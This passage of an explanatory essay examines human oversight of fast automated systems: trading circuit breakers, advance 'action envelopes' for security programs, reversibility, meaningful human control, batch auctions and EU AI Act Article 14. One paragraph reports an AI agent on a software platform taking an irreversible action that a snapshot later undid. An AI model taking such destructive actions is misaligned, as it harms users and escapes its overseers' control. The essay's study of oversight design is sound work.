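The clearest case was in China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the rule's first day, 4 January. On 7 January it reached the first limit within about 15 minutes of opening and the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that night. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell immediately. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons,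 so the rule probably didn't cause the whole drop.

The US limits are further apart, which should weaken the magnet effect. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 6%, one percentage point short of a halt. This is weak evidence against a strong magnet effect in the US market, since it is a single day and the index could easily have reached the limit.

Pausing trading in a single share also has mixed results. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that traders on the US exchange Nasdaq used pauses to work out a new price. But after a pause, prices moved more than they would have without it, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive for a while.

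Any halt also traps people in the positions they already hold. In November 2025, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago, and most of CME's markets stopped for more than ten hours. No price movement had triggered the halt, and no rule set when it would end. Traders who held CME futures could not sell them or buy more there, and those who wanted protection before the exchange reopened had to look for a similar contract elsewhere.

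## Setting limits in advance or slowing the system down

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall to a level that people chose in advance. Pre-trade controls, a robot's speed limit and the railway program's €100 cap on refunds are also set in advance, because nobody could make these decisions in time while the system is running. People can also slow a system down, as some economists and exchanges have tried to do with trading. A delay can make a market fairer, but delaying a car's braking can kill someone.

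### Authorising actions in advance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes authorising actions in advance for software security, where attacks often move too fast for a person to approve each defensive step. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which sets the kinds of action a program may take and the bounds on each. The program takes actions inside the envelope immediately, and people audit a sample afterwards. Actions outside it wait for approval, and if one can't wait, the program can't take it. Only people may change the envelope.

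For example, a program that defends a company's network might be allowed to block a suspicious internet address for an hour, after which the block expires. If the block is a mistake, an innocent user loses access for an hour. Disconnecting a working server is more serious, so Ghanem would let the program do it alone only if the company has a tested, automatic way to restore the server.

In this scheme, how much freedom a program should get depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether people can undo it and whether they have time to review the action first. It also depends on whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the program's inputs. Ghanem gives the most weight to reversibility, since people lose only money or time from a mistake they can undo. Each company decides what counts as a serious or a reversible mistake, so two companies could apply the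 scheme and reach opposite answers. The scheme is a proposal, and its central claims still need testing.

Some brokers already sell something similar to private investors. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* describes an AI agent from the broker ThinkMarkets that can place trades but can't access clients' funds. It also describes accounts at the crypto exchange Bybit that keep a bot's trading separate from the customer's main balance. A customer who puts $500 in such an account can lose at most $500, as long as the bot can't borrow.

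### A refund, a trade and a collision

Fast actions should be reversible because nobody checks them before they take effect, so mistakes can only be corrected afterwards. This argument applies well to network blocks, less well to refunds and trades, and not to collisions.

A company can easily pay a refund it wrongly refused, but it may never recover one it paid by mistake. If the railway program wrongly pays 1,000 customers €60 each and half of them return it, the company loses €30,000, although every payment was under the €100 cap. A cap on the day's total would limit this loss. The company could also hold each refund for a day, so that a reviewer who notices the fault can cancel the payments. Customers would hardly notice, since bank refunds often take several days anyway.

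A trading firm can cancel its open orders but not its completed trades. Exchanges sometimes cancel obviously wrong trades, as they did after the Flash Crash, but a firm can't rely on this, and the cancellation may hurt someone who has already resold the shares. Firms let programs trade alone because a limit on total exposure can keep the losses from a mistake affordable, not because they can reliably reverse trades.

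Read strictly, the reversibility rule would forbid most driving, because it might cause a collision, which nobody can undo. Ghanem's scheme does allow some fast, irreversible actions if a reliable independent check exists, and a car could have a separate system that checks its planned path. But the rule has a more basic problem, because it depends on doing nothing being safe. A customer has to wait if a refund program does nothing, while a car that does nothing when a child runs into the road hits the child.

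Reversibility is more useful for decisions a car makes before a hazard appears. A car that slows down beside a row of parked vans can speed up again once it has passed them, but a car that drives past at full speed may be unable to avoid a child who steps out.

Designers can also make otherwise irreversible actions reversible. Ghanem describes an incident in which an AI agent on a software platform took an action it couldn't undo, but a stored snapshot of the system allowed a recovery. The snapshot protected the user better than the agent's instructions did. Afterwards the platform separated test data from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

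### Whether an advance limit is human control

If a manager sets a limit on Monday and the program acts within it on Thursday while she is asleep, it isn't obvious that she controls what it does. The best-known answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on these weapons.

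The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A shopkeeper who would close early if she smelled smoke responds to reasons, unlike a sleepwalker who unlocks the shop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this theory into two conditions for control over a machine.

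- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: its conduct can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understood what it could do and their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the critical moment. A robot that stops when a worker breaks a light beam responds to the most important reason for stopping, the worker's safety. Its behaviour can also be traced to the engineer who set the protective zone, provided that she understood the robot's stopping distance. A clerk who approves 300 refunds an hour without reading them may satisfy neither condition, even though every payment needs his approval.

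Knight Capital failed on both counts, although its staff were at their desks throughout. Its program kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders, and nobody seems to have understood that this could happen.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people have different reasons. The €100 cap on refunds responds to the railway's wish to limit its losses, but not to the passenger's claim that the company owes her €600. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no generally accepted definition, and that critics find it too unclear to put into law. Engineers can measure how far a robot arm travels before it stops, but they have no comparable test of whether a system responds to the right reasons.

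Still, it is reasonable to say that the sleeping manager controls the program if she understood what it could do within the limit and if the limit actually constrains it. She doesn't control it if she just copied the number from last year's form, or if the number is only displayed on a screen that isn't connected to the program.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A limit set in advance seems to depend on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. Liu and Xu note that a machine with preset rules has to fall back on human judgment in conditions the rules don't cover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think this is unavoidable with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. Mitchell and her co-authors conclude that people have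 to assess what an agent does while it runs.

They also explain that asking for permission usually goes badly because an agent that keeps asking causes "approval fatigue", and its user stops reading what she approves. They recommend deliberate pauses that make the user think, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating people before they lose concentration. These measures could help someone who supervises a program that writes code for twenty minutes, but not in a trading race, where nobody has time to read even one order.

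When people fail to foresee a problem, they can revise the limits after an incident, as Citigroup did after its mistaken sale. This protects only people who come later, and only if someone notices the incident and the next failure resembles the last. A chatbot's wrong answers can continue for months because they are believable enough to go unnoticed. Ghanem adds that a check can only compare a system with its specification, so it won't detect errors in the specification itself. A person has to be responsible for looking for those errors.

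People can set a limit on harm without foreseeing its cause. An automatic limit on Knight Capital's exposure would have stopped its trading program even though nobody had foreseen the fault. A speed limit on a robot arm works equally well whether the fault is a loose cable or a bad program.

Numerical limits work only for harms that a machine can measure as they happen, through quantities such as money spent, speed or distance. When Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt false advice about his fare, there was no such quantity to limit. For harms of this kind, people can restrict what the program may do, for example by letting it link to the airline's policy but not paraphrase it. Otherwise, they have to review what it says.

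### The moral crumple zone

When a limit fails, or nobody set one, the person nearest the machine often takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

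The idea only partly fits the operator in the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, although the company's decisions had made her job harder. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she would have had time to respond if she hadn't been looking at her phone. The idea would fit much better if she had been watching the road and her only warning had been the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

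Companies sometimes blame the machine instead. Air Canada treated its chatbot as responsible for its own words, which would have left no person or company to blame. In both cases, the people who designed the system and chose how to use it avoid the question of what they should have done differently.

Advance authorisation should make accountability clearer, because a named person is responsible for each limit. In Ghanem's scheme, an "accountable owner" sets the policy and answers for the outcome. This person must be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. An operator without the time, skill or information to judge an action doesn't count as oversight.

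But requiring a signature can create a new crumple zone higher up in the company. If a company tells a junior risk manager to sign off the limits for 200 trading programs in an afternoon, it can blame her for a limit she had no way to assess. Her signature satisfies the tracing condition only if she understood what she was signing and could have refused.

### Batch auctions

People can change the rules so that speed matters less, instead of preparing for a system that acts too fast. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and treats them as if they had all arrived at the same time.

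Suppose an exchange holds a batch auction every tenth of a second. A firm is offering 100 shares at £10.00 when news makes them worth £10.02, and it doesn't cancel in time. Three fast traders each want all 100 shares. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest gets them at £10.00 and the firm loses £2. In a batch auction, being first doesn't help, so the traders have to bid against each other, up to £10.02. At the end of the interval, the exchange finds the price at which supply meets demand, now £10.02, and all trades take place at that price. The three bids are equal, so the exchange divides the shares among the traders, and the firm gets what its shares are worth.

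A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news came so late in the interval that its message made the batch and theirs missed it. With a tenth of a second between auctions, this would happen about one time in 10,000. Firms would therefore have little reason to spend money on becoming slightly faster.

The best evidence for batch auctions is about the problem they are meant to solve. The London study of trading races estimated that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. But that is what a perfect remedy would save, and batch auctions have costs of their own.

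Batch auctions allow no trades, and so no new prices, between auctions. In her survey of how markets have changed, Aldridge argues that this delay is their main drawback. She cites two studies of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which used batch auctions for years. When the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, the market worked better overall, though the effects on price accuracy were mixed. After it switched to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices barely changed. Fast traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

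Taiwan's auctions were five seconds apart, 50 times the tenth of a second in the 2015 proposal, so its experience is stronger evidence against slow auctions than against that proposal. It also suggests that the batches had been giving individual investors some protection. Aldridge's own simulation is less favourable to batch auctions. Traders as a group did 52% better on an ordinary exchange, but this result depends on her assumptions about how traders arrive and how much they mind waiting.

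Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but these don't test the proposal either. Aldridge reports that when regulators examined the auctions in 2019, 99.9% of the orders took their prices from other markets. Auctions that take their prices from continuous markets can't show what would happen if those markets closed.

*On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022) objects that trading in batches restricts every trader when a new type of order would be enough. Suppose an investor in Albany buys the same asset in New York and Chicago. Her orders take an average of 51 milliseconds to reach New York and 103 to reach Chicago, while a fast firm can send a signal between the two cities in about four. The firm sees her first order and buys in the other city before her second order arrives. Kuhle proposes letting her put the same execution time on both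 orders, which the exchanges would hold in secret until then. If she sets that time 150 milliseconds ahead, he calculates that over 99% of her trades would be simultaneous, though his own delay figures imply closer to 98%.

This is a cheap solution for an investor who splits an order, and it lets everyone else trade immediately. But it doesn't help a firm whose offer news has made out of date, since that firm still has to cancel the offer before its rivals buy.

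### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays messages without collecting them into batches. IEX, a US exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. This gives IEX's own computer time to update orders whose price is supposed to follow the wider market, before a fast trader can trade against them at the old price. The delay doesn't change which trader is first, because two orders that arrive 10 microseconds apart are still 10 microseconds apart afterwards.

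Other exchanges delay only the orders that would trade against an existing offer, which gives the firm that made the offer time to cancel it. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that this protected the firms making offers on Alpha but made trading worse across the Canadian market. An offer may also disappear when an investor tries to accept it, so the prices on the screen are less dependable than they look.

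Neither batches nor speed bumps give people time to intervene. A simple human reaction takes about 570 times as long as IEX's delay, and twice as long as the interval between auctions held every tenth of a second. But they could allow time for better automatic checks. A firm whose risk check added one millisecond would lose most of the races in London, where the median margin was 46 microseconds. With auctions every tenth of a second, the same check would make the firm miss the batch only 1% of the time. The firm could then use a check that compares an order with the whole firm's positions on that site instead of with a few stored numbers.

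### When delay is dangerous

Delay does little harm when nothing gets worse during the wait. A customer who waits a day for €60 is usually no worse off, and a tenth of a second makes no noticeable difference to a pension fund buying shares over several hours. But a firm with an out-of-date offer loses money while it waits, so proposals for slowing markets are designed to delay the orders that would take advantage of that offer.

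In emergency braking, the danger grows with every metre the car travels. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres, so it can avoid a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. If it waits one second before braking, it travels almost 14 metres in that time and hits the pedestrian at about 35 kilometres an hour. Waiting for a person to approve the braking would have this effect or worse.

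Lowering a car's speed gives the machine and any person watching more time before harm occurs, while slowing its response uses up that time. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car stops in less than 13 metres even if it waits a second before braking. A robot arm should likewise move slowly near people but stop as quickly as it can.

Companies should therefore delay actions that create a risk, but not actions that reduce it. A trading firm can hold new orders for another check, but its cancellations and kill switch should work without added delay. A refund program can wait before it sends money, but it should freeze a stolen account at once and let a person unfreeze it later.

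### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
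- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system that runs within preset limits could comply if someone also supervises it and can stop it. Limits alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the overseer has to be able to act while the system is in use. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. For instance, warning a supervisor about trusting the system too much doesn't give her time to check a result.

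No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed most of the duties for such systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

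Even then, Article 14 will apply to few of the systems that answer customers, drive cars, move robots and trade.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Whether Article 14 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Usually not high-risk, but customers must know they are dealing with AI | Usually not |
| Driverless cars | Left mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules | Not directly |
| Industrial robots | High-risk if AI performs certain safety functions | In those cases, from 2 August 2028 |
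| Trading | Not on the high-risk list | No |

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that AI-based trading is not currently on the EU AI Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, although the list is open to review every year. In finance, the list covers uses that determine what individuals can get, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A trading program that deals directly with people may still have to disclose that it is AI.

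RTS 6 narrows the gap this leaves, since it already requires trading firms to have limits, monitoring and a kill switch. ESMA also expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessment and to be able to explain how it affects their programs' decisions. Explaining this could be difficult for a firm whose program learned its strategy from data.

A customer-service program is normally subject only to the disclosure duty in Article 50, which the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect. Under that duty, the customer must be told that she is talking to a machine, but she gets no right to speak to a person. The same program could become high-risk if a bank also used it to decide who gets a loan. The boundaries may still change, because the European Commission has published only draft guidelines on high-risk classification and on disclosure, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on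 the Digital Omnibus*.

Article 14 of the Act doesn't itself bind carmakers, since the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. When the Commission writes new vehicle approval rules for AI that performs a safety function, it must take the Act's requirements into account, including those on human oversight.

Robots are the most likely of the four to come under Article 14, since the National Law Review lists machinery among the products with built-in AI whose deadline has moved. A robot that repeats a fixed path behind a light curtain probably contains no AI as the Act defines it. A camera program that has learned to recognise people and stops the arm when it detects one is a much clearer case, because a worker's safety depends on it. Article 14 would require a person to be able to monitor and stop that system, but they would often be too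 slow to step in if it missed a worker close to the arm.
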